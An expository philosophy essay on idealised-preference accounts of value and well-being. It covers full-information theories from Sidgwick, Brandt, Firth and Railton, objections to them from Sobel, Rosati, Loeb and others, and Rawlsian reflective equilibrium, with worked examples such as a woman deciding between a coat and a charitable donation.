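# Defining an Agent's Values by Idealised Preferences, and the Objection That Moral Belief Becomes Belief About Belief

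## Why values are defined by what an agent would want, and not by what the agent wants now

Metaethics asks what moral and evaluative claims mean and what, if anything, makes them true. Some metaethical views hold that a thing is good for someone, or right, because of how somebody responds to it. David Enoch notes in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook* that few of these views count every response. Most count the responses a person would have in better conditions, such as knowing all the relevant facts or having reflected for a long time. An *idealised-preference account* is any view on which the attitudes that an agent (or an observer) would have under improved conditions determine what the agent values, or what is good or right.

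The idea of defining value by what an agent would want has a long history in the theory of well-being. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, traces it to John Stuart Mill's competent judge test, on which the better of two options for you is the one you would prefer for its own sake, moral considerations aside, if you were fully acquainted with both. Henry Sidgwick, Richard Brandt, John Harsanyi, John Rawls and Peter Railton, among others, developed or endorsed accounts of this sort. A standing difficulty for these accounts is that if being good is being what one would judge good on reflection, then a moral belief looks like a belief about one's own beliefs rather than about what is good. The simplest way to avoid this difficulty would be to define value by what people actually want, so it matters why these philosophers chose idealised preferences instead.

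### Where actual desires go wrong

In a standard example from *Internal and external reasons*, Bernard Williams (1981) describes a man who wants a gin and tonic and believes that the stuff in front of him is gin, when it is petrol. Williams concludes that the man has no reason to mix it with tonic and drink it, though the man thinks he does. Williams still feels some pull towards saying that he has a reason, because if the man did drink it, his desire and belief would explain his action in the same way as if it had been gin.

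Under Williams's rule, a desire gives no reason for an act if the desire depends on a false belief, or if the agent is wrong to think that the act would help to satisfy it. The petrol drinker meets either condition, depending on which desire we ascribe to him. His desire to drink what is in this bottle exists only because he mistakes the petrol for gin. His desire to drink gin doesn't depend on that mistake, but this bottle won't satisfy it.

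On the second description, the man is mistaken only about means, and a defender of actual desires can reply that he should go by his desire for gin. A stronger objection to actual desires needs a case where the problem is with something a person wants for its own sake. *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (Heathwood 2014) describes someone who badly wants a slice of cherry pie for its own sake and does not know that he has developed a severe allergy to cherries. The usual remedy is to go by what he would want if he knew and vividly appreciated all the non-evaluative facts.

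Heathwood doubts that we need to appeal to idealised desires to explain the case. He argues that eating the pie is good in itself for a man who wants it that much, but bad for him all things considered, because it frustrates many of his other desires, such as not to feel sick and to go on a hike. This explanation uses only his actual desires, and it doesn't assume that he would lose his appetite for pie if he were well informed, which he might not.

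This reply works for the pie case because the mistaken desire leads to frustration later. The same would be true of one of Sobel's cases, a woman desperate to marry a high-school sweetheart with whom, unknown to her, she is incompatible. Sobel's other case is harder to treat this way. A person who would love pineapple has never tasted it and has no desire to, so going without it frustrates none of his desires. One can say that he would want the taste once he had it in his mouth, and perhaps that is enough for a theory of well-being, but anyone who says so is no longer relying only on what he wants now.

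Not every correction starts from a false belief. Williams points out that someone may favour a development because he has not imagined what it would be like, and may lose the desire when he does. Imagination can also create desires. In such cases the agent's wants change when he takes in the facts, even though he may already have had all of them written down in front of him.

### Wanting a thing and thinking it good

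So far, "what someone cares about" has covered both wanting something and thinking it good, but a person can want something without thinking it good. *Free Agency* (Watson, 1975) describes a mother who feels a sudden urge to drown her bawling child in the bath, and a squash player who, during a humiliating defeat, wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. Both want to do these things, but neither thinks doing them would be even slightly good. The player sees no value at all in his opponent's injury, rather than some value that other considerations outweigh.

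Desires that diverge from a person's values need not be passing impulses. Watson contrasts two men who both desire sex. One chooses celibacy as the most fulfilling life for him, but counts the sex he gives up as a loss. The other thinks his sexual inclinations are the work of the devil and sees no loss in abstaining, because he places no value on sex. A milder and much more familiar divergence occurs when a person values two things and most strongly wants the one he values less.

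Some philosophers resist drawing the line so sharply. *Desiring the Bad under the Guise of the Good* defends the old idea that to desire a thing is to be in a state in which the thing seems good. That may well be right, but a thing can seem good to someone who doesn't judge it good. A stick half under water looks bent to people who know it is straight, and the object of the mother's urge could seem good to her in this thin sense while she judges it horrible.

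It is harder to explain how judging something good leads to wanting it. Michael Smith sets out the problem in his part of a symposium, Smith, Lewis and Johnston (1989), *Dispositional Theories of Value*. Moral judgements seem to express beliefs. Someone who judges an act right seems thereby to have some motive to do it, or else to be irrational, and motives consist partly of desires. But believing something about the world is different from wanting something, so it is unclear how a belief could necessarily bring a desire with it. Smith's preferred answer is that to believe an act right is to believe that one would be disposed to favour it under suitable conditions, where favouring is a kind of desiring. Idealised-preference accounts therefore have a second attraction besides correcting mistakes, which is that they may explain why moral opinions motivate people.

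### Four things one might be defining

Philosophers have used idealised attitudes in accounts of at least four different subjects, and the formulas look so alike that they are easy to confuse.

Some philosophers have used idealised preferences to define a person's good, or well-being, meaning how well life goes for the person who lives it. Sidgwick formulated, but did not ultimately endorse, the view that a person's good is what she would desire if she could perfectly foresee, emotionally as well as intellectually, what attaining it would be like. Rawls later defined a person's good by the plan of life she would choose after careful reflection on all the relevant facts. Heathwood, drawing on Railton, traces part of the appeal of this approach to the thought that nothing can be good in itself for a person if she would find it in no way attractive even if she were rational and aware.

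A person's reasons for action extend beyond his own well-being. Someone who gives up his life for a stranger may have excellent reason to do so even if it does him no good. Sobel notes that an account of well-being therefore has to pick out a subset of the person's informed desires, which has proved difficult, while theorists of reasons typically haven't seen a need to. In Williams's account of reasons, a reason must connect with something in the agent's existing motivations, which include loyalties, projects and habits of evaluation as well as plain desires. His example, from Henry James, is Owen Wingrave, whose family insist that he join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life. If nothing he cares about would lead him, through deliberation, to enlist, then on Williams's view he has no reason to enlist, whatever his family say.

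Moral rightness, by contrast, seems not to depend on what the agent wants. Smith reports an illustration from Philippa Foot. If we tell a man that he should catch the noon train and he then stops wanting to go home, we withdraw the advice. But we don't withdraw the judgement that he shouldn't have been cruel, even if he truthfully replies that kindness would have served no desire of his. This makes it awkward to base rightness on the acting agent's desires, and some theorists appeal instead to an ideal observer, whose reactions set the standard for everybody. *Moral Response-Dependence, Ideal Observers, and the Motive of Duty* (2004) groups ideal-observer theories with divine command theories and dispositional theories of value, since all of them characterise moral properties by the reactions of certain individuals.

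The fourth subject is the meaning of moral words. A philosopher may claim that "right" *means* something like "what we would favour under suitable conditions". Smith holds a theory of this sort, and he remarks that someone could accept such an analysis and still think that nothing is right, because nothing in the world fits it. One could also hold that ideal responses make things good but deny that anyone who uses the word "good" is talking about ideal responses. The worry about moral belief is most pressing for accounts of meaning, because what a word means bears directly on what people believe when they use it to state their beliefs.

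### The schema

Most of these accounts share a form:

> X is valuable relative to A if and only if, and because, A under idealisation I would have attitude R to X.

David Lewis proposes a closely related account in *Dispositional theories of value* (1989, republished 2009), his contribution to the same symposium. On this account, the values are exactly those things of the right kind that we would tend to value if conditions were ideal. Lewis then asks what the right kind is, which conditions are ideal, who "we" are and what attitude valuing is. These questions correspond to the four letters.

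X is the thing being evaluated, such as an act, a state of affairs, or a whole life, and A is the agent. In *idealising subjectivism*, A's own idealised responses determine what is valuable relative to A. What is valuable relative to Owen Wingrave may therefore not be valuable relative to his family. Theorists of rightness often replace A with an observer, or with all of us, and drop the relativity to an agent.

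I stands for the improvements: more information, better reasoning, a livelier imagination, and the removal of inconsistency. The *ideal self* is the agent as he or she would be after these improvements. The informed-desire theory limits the ideal self's information to *non-evaluative* facts. If that information included facts about what is good, those facts would have to exist before the ideal self responded to anything, and the definition would presuppose what it is meant to define.

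R is the *evaluative attitude*, the response that the account relies on. It might be a desire, an approval, or a judgement that X is good. Watson's cases show that such a judgement is different from a desire or an approval.

The remaining words, "and because", answer a question from Plato's *Euthyphro*. Euthyphro tells Socrates that piety is what is dear to the gods. Socrates objects that the gods disagree, so the same act could please Zeus and offend Cronos, and the two men amend the definition to what *all* the gods love. Socrates then asks whether the gods love the pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it.

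Euthyphro chooses the first. He also agrees that what is dear to the gods is dear to them because they love it, which is hard to deny. These two answers are inconsistent with his definition. If being pious and being dear to the gods were the same thing, either phrase could replace the other, and Euthyphro's first answer would become the claim that the gods love certain acts because those acts are dear to them. But he has just agreed to the reverse, that the acts are dear to the gods because the gods love them. So being pious and being dear to the gods are different, and Socrates complains that Euthyphro has given him only an attribute of piety when he had asked for its essence.

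The definition of piety fails even if all the gods love every pious act and no others. Likewise, what ideal selves want could match what is good without making it good. An ideal response *tracks* value if it detects what is good anyway, and it *constitutes* value if the thing is good because of the response. A philosopher who thinks that things are good independently of anyone's attitudes could accept the schema if it said only "if and only if", on the ground that sufficiently well-informed people would notice what is good and want it. She has to reject the word "because". Sobel defines subjectivism about well-being by the claim that the right sort of desire grounds the truth about what is good for a person, and doesn't merely track it. Agreement among ideal selves would not settle whether their responses track or constitute value, since they might agree because they all detect the same value,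 or there might be a common value because they all agree.

Idealising subjectivists give the answer that Euthyphro rejected. Socrates' argument does not refute them, because it relies on Euthyphro's admission that the gods love pious acts for being pious, and idealising subjectivists admit nothing similar about the ideal self. They still have to explain what the ideal self is responding to, if X is good only because of that response. The natural explanation is that it responds to ordinary features of X, such as that X would stop someone's pain. Enoch uses the same distinction to press a further problem, which is whether they can also explain why the response has to be an idealised one.

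### Ana's coat

Ana wants to buy an expensive coat and thinks that buying it is permissible. She also knows that she could give the money away and save a child in a distant country. Unlike in the petrol case, she isn't mistaken about what she is getting, and she would wear the coat happily for years. Her actual desires favour the coat, and since buying it wouldn't lead to much frustration later, the sum that counted against the cherry pie doesn't count against the coat. But we can easily imagine Ana thinking harder about the child and deciding that she had been wrong, either about what she most cared about or about what was permissible.

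An idealised-preference account is meant to explain what such a mistake would be. Let X be giving the money to save the child, and let I be a full and vivid understanding of what the money would do. If R is a desire, we ask whether Ana would want the money to go to the child if she had that understanding. If R is a moral judgement, we ask whether she would then believe that she ought to give it. The answers might differ, because an informed Ana could believe that she ought to give the money and still want the coat more.

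The objection about moral belief depends on whether R is a desire or a moral belief. If R is a desire, then on this account Ana's belief that the coat is permissible is a belief about what an informed Ana would want her to do. If R is a moral belief, Ana's belief is about what an informed Ana would believe permissible, and the definition of "permissible" seems circular.

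## Full-information definitions

In a *full-information account*, the I in the schema stands for knowledge of all the relevant facts, a vivid grasp of them, and freedom from errors of reasoning. Sidgwick, Brandt and Railton each used such conditions to define what is good for a person in terms of that person's own informed desires. Roderick Firth used them to define what is right in terms of the reactions of an imaginary observer.

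### Sidgwick, Brandt and Firth

Sidgwick's version comes from *The Methods of Ethics*. In the form of the schema, it is roughly this:

> X is part of A's good on the whole if and only if A would now desire X on the whole, given accurate foresight and adequate imagination of the consequences of every course of action open to A.

A student choosing between medicine and the violin may foresee that ten years of either would leave her glad to have chosen it. Because of the word "now", Sidgwick's formula depends on what she would want today with both futures in view. Her later gladness is one of the things she foresees, and it counts only as much as she now cares about it.

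The formula mentions only facts about desire, some of them hypothetical. Sidgwick thought it left out that when we call something good for us on the whole, we seem to imply that it is reasonable to aim at it. He preferred to define a person's good as what she would desire if her desires were in harmony with reason and she considered only her own existence. This definition includes a normative word, "reason", in its conditions.

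Brandt wanted a definition with no such word in it. He argued, as Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, reports, that "good" should mean "rational to desire", and that a desire is rational if one would have it after a process he called *cognitive psychotherapy*. The process has four steps:

1. The patient collects the available information, which means whatever the science of his day accepts, any further factual claims that public evidence justifies, and the principles of logic.
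2. He picks out the items that would have some specific effect on his desires.
3. He represents each of these to himself vividly, and does so repeatedly, at times when it can act on the desire in question.
4. He sees which desires have survived and which new ones have appeared.

Brandt described this as value-free reflection. Nobody may steer the patient with moral language, prestige or rewards, so any change in his desires comes from the information alone.

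Adrian Piper, in *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a chapter of *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, describes the test's typical target as an idiosyncratic association from childhood. A man who nearly drowned in a river as a boy may now dislike all swimming. The test counts his dislike as irrational if it fades once he has pictured the depth of the local pool often enough. Piper objects that this separates healthy desires from unhealthy ones rather than rational desires from irrational ones. The objection seems right, because a hatred so deep that no information would weaken it passes the test, and repetition may destroy a desire that has nothing wrong with it. Allan Gibbard gave the example of someone who thinks so vividly about other people's digestion that he no longer wants to dine in company.

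Another of Piper's objections is less persuasive. Brandt wrote that a desire is irrational only to the extent that repeated self-stimulation "would actually diminish it". Piper replies that the word "would" already moves from what is actual to what is merely conceivable. But even if a lump of sugar never gets wet, it is a fact about the sugar that it would dissolve in water, and not merely something we can conceive.

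The first step causes its own problem because it limits the patient to the science of his day. In 1840, accepted science gave no reason to avoid a surgeon who went straight from the dissecting room to the operating table. A patient who wanted that surgeon could have rehearsed all the science of 1840 and still wanted him. On Brandt's definition, having that surgeon was good for him, but it would have been bad for a man with the same body and desires fifty years later. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, regards this sort of relativity as implausible. Removing the limit gives the patient all the facts, including undiscovered ones, but no patient could then carry out the procedure.

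Firth's *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952) defines rightness, and puts an observer in the place of A:

> X is right if and only if any ideal observer would react to X with approval of the relevant kind.

Firth identified the observer's traits by considering why we ordinarily distrust moral opinions, including our own. We distrust people who are ignorant or can't imagine how others feel, so the observer knows all the non-ethical facts and is "omnipercipient", able to imagine them all vividly and at once. The observer is also disinterested, with no desires that favour particular people, and dispassionate, with no emotions such as jealousy or love directed at particular people. Finally, the observer is consistent and in all other respects a normal human being. Since the definition covers *any* ideal observer, an act is not right if even one would dissent.

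For Sidgwick and Brandt, R is a desire, as it is in the later dispositional theories of Lewis and Smith. Firth's approval is harder to classify. If the relevant kind of approval is just thinking an act right, his definition is circular, so he needs a reaction that we can identify without mentioning rightness.

### Railton's move from wants to advice

In *Moral Realism* (1986), Railton describes Lonnie, a traveller who feels miserable in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't realise that he is dehydrated. The milk he desires isn't desirable for him, because it is hard to digest and would make him worse, while plenty of clear fluid would soon make him better.

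To define what is desirable, Railton imagines giving a person, A, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, together with full factual information about his body, mind, history and circumstances. The result is A+. Sidgwick's formula would now go by what A+ wants. Railton goes by what A+ would want A to want:

> X is good for A if and only if A+ would want A to want or seek X, were A+ to find himself in A's actual condition and circumstances.

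This is the *advice model*. It is needed because becoming A+ changes what A has use for. Railton's example is information. A+ presumably wants no more of it, since he knows he has it all, but more information might still do A a great deal of good. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, describes the reverse problem. An uneducated labourer's informed self may have discovered the joy of proving difficult theorems, but that self's desire to tackle a mathematical question has little bearing on a good life for the labourer.

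The two versions can give different answers about what is good for Ana. Suppose she wonders whether to spend an evening finding out how the charity uses its money. Informed Ana already knows, so she doesn't want to spend an evening that way herself. If we go by what informed Ana wants for herself, the evening would do Ana no good. But informed Ana may well want Ana to spend the evening that way, and on the advice model this makes it good for Ana.

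The answers can also differ over the coat. Informed Ana might grasp the child's situation so vividly that no coat could give her any pleasure, and so want the money to go to the child. But she also knows that the actual Ana would stop thinking about the child within a week, feel cold and shabby all winter, and resent giving the money away. Imagining herself back in that position, she might want Ana to want the coat, or a cheaper coat and a smaller donation.

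This tells us only what is good for Ana, but she was asking what is permissible. Railton defines moral rightness separately, as what we would rationally approve of if we had full and vivid information and counted the interests of everyone affected equally (quoted in the blog Atheist Ethicist, 2016). On this definition, the child's life counts at its full value against the coat, so buying the coat could be good for Ana and still be wrong.

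The advice model works only if the informed self gives the right kind of advice, and Shemmer doubts that anything guarantees this. If John wants his neighbour to clean their common path more often, it doesn't follow that cleaning it would be good for the neighbour. Informed Ana also has goals of her own, and what she wants for Ana might serve those goals instead. Requiring her to be benevolent would make the account circular, because being benevolent towards someone means aiming at that person's well-being, which is what the account was meant to define.

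Railton's wording partly answers the objection. A+ considers what he would want if he were to find himself in A's condition, and John would probably wish for less sweeping if he expected to become the neighbour. This replaces benevolence with something like self-interest, which is easier to describe without mentioning well-being. But Railton concedes that A+ may be unable to set aside the desires he has in his own, improved condition, and compares this to a measuring instrument that disturbs what it measures. Also, some of A+'s wishes are not about himself. Informed Ana may still care about the child while she imagines being Ana again. The child's rescue would then be part of Ana's own good, which seems wrong even if she ought to pay for it.

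Railton's view of what explains the informed self's verdict complicates his place in the schema. Lonnie's informed self would reach his verdict from facts about Lonnie's constitution, tastes and surroundings. Railton holds that these facts, not the verdict, make it true that clear fluids are good for Lonnie. He compares this to radioactive decay. Someone who knew all the physics might be exactly one-fifth confident that a sample of uranium will decay at a certain rate. That person's confidence is one fifth because the objective probability is one fifth, not the other way round.

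In the terms used earlier, the wants of A+ would then track A's good and not constitute it. But the comparison with uranium is not quite exact. The laws of physics fix the probability whether or not anyone is well informed. Lonnie's dehydration and his dislike of plain water are also facts regardless of what anyone knows, but it is hard to see what makes the dehydration count in favour of drinking water and the dislike count against it, apart from how Lonnie would respond if he understood both. If nothing else makes them count in these ways, his informed response is still part of what makes the water good for him.

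Railton wants the facts to play this role because he thinks a person's good can explain what happens to him, including how his desires change. In the story, Lonnie drinks the milk and feels worse. Then he buys some 7-Up because the sign looks familiar, and he feels better by the next morning. After several such trips he comes to want clear drinks when he is ill, without learning why they help. His good has shaped his desires even though he has never thought about an informed self.

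### Whether anyone could be fully informed

All four definitions assume that being fully informed is one definite condition, so that there is a fact about how a person in that condition would respond. Velleman objected that a person has to represent facts to herself in some way, and different representations of the same facts can affect her desires differently.

Ana could learn what her money would do from a photograph of a child, a table of mortality rates, or a doctor's account of the treatment, all of which could be accurate. The photograph might make her give the money at once, while the table might leave her unmoved. Requiring vividness favours the photograph, but the table may contain more information, and she could picture a winter without a coat just as vividly. Giving her every representation would not solve the problem, because the order and the amount of repetition could affect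 what she ends up wanting. The definition could require her to represent the facts in whatever way brings out their real importance, but it would then rely on a prior notion of importance.

In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), Sobel argues that the problem is more fundamental than the choice of representation. A person's well-being depends on which of her possible lives would be best for her, and to compare them properly she has to know what each would be like to live. He considers two models of how she could learn this.

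On the *report model*, she receives an accurate and detailed description of each life. Sobel thinks this fails because some experiences reveal things that a description can't convey to someone who has never had a similar one. For example, someone who has never tasted pineapple wouldn't learn what it tastes like from even a very good description.

On the *experiential model*, she lives each of the lives herself. She might live them one after another, remembering them all. But suppose one of the lives belongs to a woman who has never left her village and has never wanted to. Someone who remembers living in Paris can't live that life. She can only find out what village life is like for a person with memories of Paris. To avoid this problem, we could have her forget everything before each new life begins and recover all the memories at the end. She would then have lived every life as its owner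 would live it, but she would still have to look back and choose between them. Remembering that the village once seemed enough is different from finding it enough, and her reaction to the memory will depend on the tastes and standards she has at that moment. The village life and the Paris life gave her different standards, and the restored memories don't determine which she should use.

*Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (Rosati 1995) reaches a similar conclusion. Rosati describes the ideal behind these accounts as a "bird's-eye point of view" that takes in all the points of view one would have in one's various lives. Norlin (1995), reviewing the article, explains Rosati's worry by comparing two choices. Choosing between liquorice and peach ice cream doesn't change your tastes, but choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute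 obtuseness does, because you will cultivate certain sensibilities or stifle them. An adviser who could appreciate both lives from the inside would have to be so changeable that she had no personality of her own with which to prefer one. Norlin thinks Rosati shows that such an adviser is very hard to imagine, but not that she is impossible.

Whether being A+ is difficult or impossible matters to the logic of the definition. On the usual treatment of conditionals, anything follows from an impossible supposition. If nobody could possibly be A+, it would be true both that A+ would want Ana to buy the coat and that A+ would want her not to, and everything would be good for everyone. If A+ is impossible only for creatures with human psychology, the definition can still distinguish good from bad, but A+ has to be a different sort of creature.

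Railton anticipated the general worry in a note. He points out that we are often sure how one more piece of information would change someone's desires, as when Lonnie learns what milk would do to him. A complete change of belief might consist of many such small changes. He admits that this works only if the order of the changes doesn't affect the result, which he calls a "big if". Sobel's cases suggest that order does matter, since someone who has already lived in Paris would experience the village differently.

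A defender can also drop the demand for a complete ranking. Ana doesn't need to live through ten years of untreated toothache to know that they would be worse for her than ten years without it, and any informed self would agree, however she had acquired her information. Where informed selves disagree, as they might about the village and Paris, we could say that neither life is better for Ana. Railton already allows that several alternatives may be equally best. But Sobel's case is probably not a tie. If two lives were equally good, adding a small sum of money to one would make it better, and it is hard to believe that fifty pounds would settle the choice between Paris and the village. On this reply, full-information accounts give determinate answers for easy comparisons and leave many of the difficult ones open.

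### Whether the informed self has authority over the actual one

Rosati also argues that even if a sufficiently powerful mind could survey and rank all of Ana's possible lives, Ana might have no reason to care about the ranking. This argument rests on a version of internalism, the view that something can be good for a person only if it connects with what she is able to care about.

Norlin illustrates how full information could break the connection. A man freely points out his friends' faults. His adviser must feel with them to fully grasp what this does to them, so the adviser has a capacity for empathy that the man lacks. The adviser wants him to be gentler, but a man without empathy may care no more about that wish than someone who hates chocolate cares about what a chocolate-obsessed version of himself would order in a restaurant.

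The advice model does not remove the problem, even though the adviser considers the man's own situation. As Shemmer reports the argument, the actual person may reply that the informed one isn't really her. Rosati herself doesn't think this reply always succeeds. In her view, we can accept the authority of an informed standpoint so long as it addresses the concerns that made us look for one. The blunt man may have wondered whether he was a good friend, in which case the adviser's empathy is relevant to something he already cares about. Otherwise, it isn't obvious why he should listen.

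Rosati also objects that full-information accounts identify a person with her present motivations and so leave no proper room for questions about what kind of person to be. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that a person's ideals for herself are among her motivations. This seems a good answer for anyone who has such ideals. Ana may want to be more generous, and informed Ana can take that wish into account along with her wish for the coat. The reply works less well for the blunt man if he is content with himself.

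Loeb begins his objection with cases that make full information seem attractive. He would stop wanting to drink from a glass if he learnt that it held poison instead of water. He would stop wanting a certain man hanged if he learnt that the man was the defence attorney and not the accused. And he would be less inclined to give up philosophy to become a lifeguard if he heard that lifeguards earn even less than philosophers. Each change seems to be an improvement due to better information, but in each case he learns only one fact and remains the same person. He argues that a fully informed counterpart would be so different from the actual person that it is hard to see how even the counterpart's wishes *for* that person could be relevant to that person's good.

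This seems a serious gap in the argument for full information. The glass of poison supports correcting one error, and we can accept a hundred such corrections without accepting that the best guide to Ana's good is someone who has made them all and has also lived as a villager and as a Parisian. Railton could reply that there is no principled place to stop, because if one more fact is always an improvement, having all the facts would be best. But the diner who dwells on digestion shows that one more fact is not always an improvement.

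Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, restates the worry about authority as part of a trilemma. David is miserable in a foreign country and wants to turn on the radio, unaware that there is a music festival near his flat. Informed David would want him to go, and enjoying music, unlike drinking clear fluids, is supposed to be good for him in itself. If informed David chooses the festival because David already loves music, then David's good depends on his present state of mind, and Railton wanted it to be independent of that. If David would come to love music only after idealisation, it isn't clear why this gives the actual David, who may feel nothing when he hears it, any reason to go. And if we can't know what informed David would choose, Zhuang suspects that the account ends up defining what is good for David as what David thinks is good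 for him.

The suspicion of circularity is hard to justify. There can be a fact about what informed David would want even if nobody else can discover it, and a want need not be an opinion about what is good. Railton can also accept that David's good depends on his present state of mind, because he bases a person's interests on facts that include the person's existing tastes. He denies only that our opinions about a person's interests determine what those interests are. Rosati's question still arises if David would love music only after idealisation. The advice model helps a little, because an adviser who knows that David would be bored at the concert presumably wouldn't send him. But if one evening there would begin a lifelong love of music, the adviser might send him anyway, and could not appeal to any feeling David has now.

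### Less information, or none

One response to these objections is to drop the information condition. Murphy (1999), in *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, compares the imagined situation of an informed self with Rawls's original position, in which people choose principles of justice without knowing their own place in society. Critics of Rawls objected that people without particular attachments are too abstract to choose anything, much as Sobel objects that our ability to value things depends on limitations that full information removes. Others asked why choices made in an imaginary position should bind actual people, which is Rosati's question about the adviser. Murphy concludes that desire theorists would do best to rely on what people actually desire.

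The simple theory handles Loeb's opening cases the same way it handled the petrol. The thirsty man, for example, wants water, and the poison wouldn't satisfy that desire. The theory still has trouble with the untasted pineapple, and with Ana, who would get exactly the coat she wants. If thinking harder about the child would change her mind, Murphy's theory can count this as a new desire, but not as one that shows her what was good for her before she had it.

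Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, defends a position between actual and ideal preference theories. *Actual* preference theories identify welfare with the satisfaction of whatever preferences people happen to have. *Ideal* theories, which he rejects as untenable, are based on the preferences people would have with complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities. The *informed* theories he defends are based on preferences that people can form from accurate information and careful judgement about their options. These preferences need not be fully informed or perfectly consistent, and how much information is enough may vary with the person and the choice.

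A condition this modest avoids most of Sobel's and Rosati's objections. It doesn't require anyone to live all of Ana's possible lives, and Ana is still recognisably herself after reading the charity's report. Norlin made a similar suggestion thirty years earlier. He thought Rosati might be able to accept a full-information account if "full information" meant everything a person is capable of knowing. Rosati already allows that a person's good depends on what that person would care about in ordinary good conditions, when calm and aware of the information available to them.

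Some economists object that informed theories assume a rational agent hidden inside each of us, with consistent preferences that our mistakes conceal. Psychology offers little evidence that these preferences are real attitudes, and if they are merely hypothetical, they may have too little to do with the actual person's welfare. Fumagalli replies that the theory needs no hidden agent, because it sets conditions for preferences to meet without specifying the process that produces them. His example comes from the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, who call one option unambiguously better for a person than another if she never chooses the second when the first is available. When her choices vary with some irrelevant feature of the situation, they treat the matter as indeterminate, unless one of the choices depends on a demonstrable mistake about the options.

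Velleman's problem reappears here, because how someone presents the facts to Ana is such a feature. Suppose she gives the money away after seeing the photograph and buys the coat after reading the table. Neither the photograph nor the table misdescribes her options. By the Bernheim and Rangel test, it is then indeterminate which choice is better for her. Fumagalli accepts that we will sometimes get only indeterminate answers, but argues that we can often narrow the range. For example, if the amount someone will pay for something varies with the presentation, we can at least set an upper and a lower limit. That may be good enough for an economist evaluating a policy, but it is less help to Ana, who has to decide whether to buy the coat.

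Critics have said that no amount of information could turn the fact that someone prefers a thing into the fact that it is good for her. Fumagalli replies partly with his main argument, that satisfying well-informed and consistent preferences tends to give people higher "welfare-relevant payoffs". Ill-informed preferences often get in the way of people's own goals, and people with intransitive preferences (who prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A) may accept a series of trades that is certain to leave them worse off. This is good evidence that informed preferences track welfare, but he makes the stronger claim that satisfying them constitutes welfare. If we can measure the payoffs without consulting informed preferences, the evidence fits just as well with the view that welfare is something else, which informed people are better at finding. If we can't, it is unclear what "higher" payoffs could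 mean except that more of the person's informed preferences are satisfied.

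## Definitions by reflective equilibrium and extrapolation

Full-information accounts improve an agent mainly by giving her facts. But Ana could have every fact about the coat and the child and still hold moral opinions that don't fit together. A person is in *reflective equilibrium* when she has adjusted her moral judgements and her general principles to each other until they agree. In the schema, I stands for this adjustment, and R is normally a moral judgement, whereas for Sidgwick, Brandt and Railton it was a desire.

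### From rules of inference to principles of justice

Nelson Goodman described the process, though not under this name, in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), where he discussed how we justify rules of inference, such as those we use to generalise from observed cases. As Norman Daniels explains in an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, we check rules and the particular inferences we accept against each other. We amend a rule if it permits an inference we can't accept, and give up an inference if it breaks a rule we refuse to amend. For example, a gambler may feel sure that red is due after a run of black, but he should drop this inference if it conflicts with rules about chance that account for many other inferences he accepts.

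Goodman didn't think we could have any further guarantee that the rules are correct. Mikhail (2011), in *Rawls' Concept of Reflective Equilibrium and Its Original Function*, quotes him as saying that a "hard-and-fast line" between justifying induction and describing how people practise it distorts the problem. This matters for ethics because critics of reflective equilibrium complain that it describes people's moral opinions when it should justify them.

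John Rawls gave the idea its name in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and applied it to morality. For one person, the process goes roughly like this:

1. She collects her *considered judgements*, which are the moral judgements she makes confidently when she is well informed, calm, and has nothing to gain from the answer.
2. She looks for general principles that account for these judgements and extend to cases where she has no firm view.
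3. Where a principle conflicts with a judgement, she revises one of them.
4. She compares her principles with rival ones, considers the arguments for each, and revises again.
5. She stops when her principles and judgements agree, though a new case or argument may start her off again.

Rawls exempts nothing from revision. He treats even the conviction that racial discrimination is unjust as a provisional fixed point, which a principle has to fit unless there is good reason to give it up.

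The requirement that judgements be confident is more questionable. Carl Knight's current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Reflective Equilibrium*, considers someone with far-right commitments who feels a faint attraction to equality and liberty. If he has to discard his hesitant judgements at the start, he loses the ones that most deserve consideration. It seems better to include hesitant judgements and give them little weight.

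### Narrow and wide equilibrium

Someone who leaves out the comparison with rival principles reaches a *narrow* reflective equilibrium. She ends up with roughly the moral outlook she began with, minus some irregularities. Someone who considers a broad range of alternatives and arguments reaches a *wide* reflective equilibrium, and her outlook may change completely. Ideally she would consider every principle she might plausibly accept and all the relevant philosophical arguments. Rawls doubted that anyone could do this and settled for comparing his own theory with a few well-known rivals.

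Even comparing cases can lead people to unexpected conclusions. In an example from Daniels, many people assume that a patient's age, like race, should make no difference to who gets medical treatment. But everyone ages, while people don't change race, so a policy that treats the old and the young differently may treat everyone alike over a whole life. Someone who notices this may come to accept rationing by age in some conditions while still rejecting rationing by race.

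Daniels describes a narrow equilibrium as a person's considered judgements paired with the principles that systematise them. A wide equilibrium adds the background theories that support the principles, such as theories about what persons are like or what morality is for. He also requires these theories to have some support of their own. If Ana believed a theory of the person only because it favoured a principle she already liked, the theory would add nothing to the case for the principle.

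### A method of inquiry or a definition

One can use reflective equilibrium to find out what is right without thinking that it makes anything right. Daniels presents it as an account of justification, not of truth. Used this way, Ana's equilibrium gives her good grounds for a moral belief, much as a careful investigation gives a detective good grounds for naming a culprit. Either conclusion could still be false.

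Rawls also used reflective equilibrium descriptively. He compared moral theory to the study of grammar, since native speakers can tell good sentences from bad ones without being able to state the rules. In his view, the best account of a person's sense of justice fits the judgements they would make in reflective equilibrium, not those they made before considering any theory. Mikhail argues that Rawls could consistently pursue both aims, because the same principles might describe people's moral capacity and also be rational to choose.

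Daniels thinks the comparison with grammar fails because, once we have found the rules behind someone's speech, we don't ask whether he *should* have that grammar, but we do ask whether he should have his moral principles. Mikhail replies that Daniels has redefined wide equilibrium to exclude psychology, since Rawls counted both narrow and wide equilibrium as part of the study of our moral sensibility. This seems right as a reading of Rawls, but it doesn't answer Daniels's question, because a person who has learnt what his principles are can still wonder whether they are correct.

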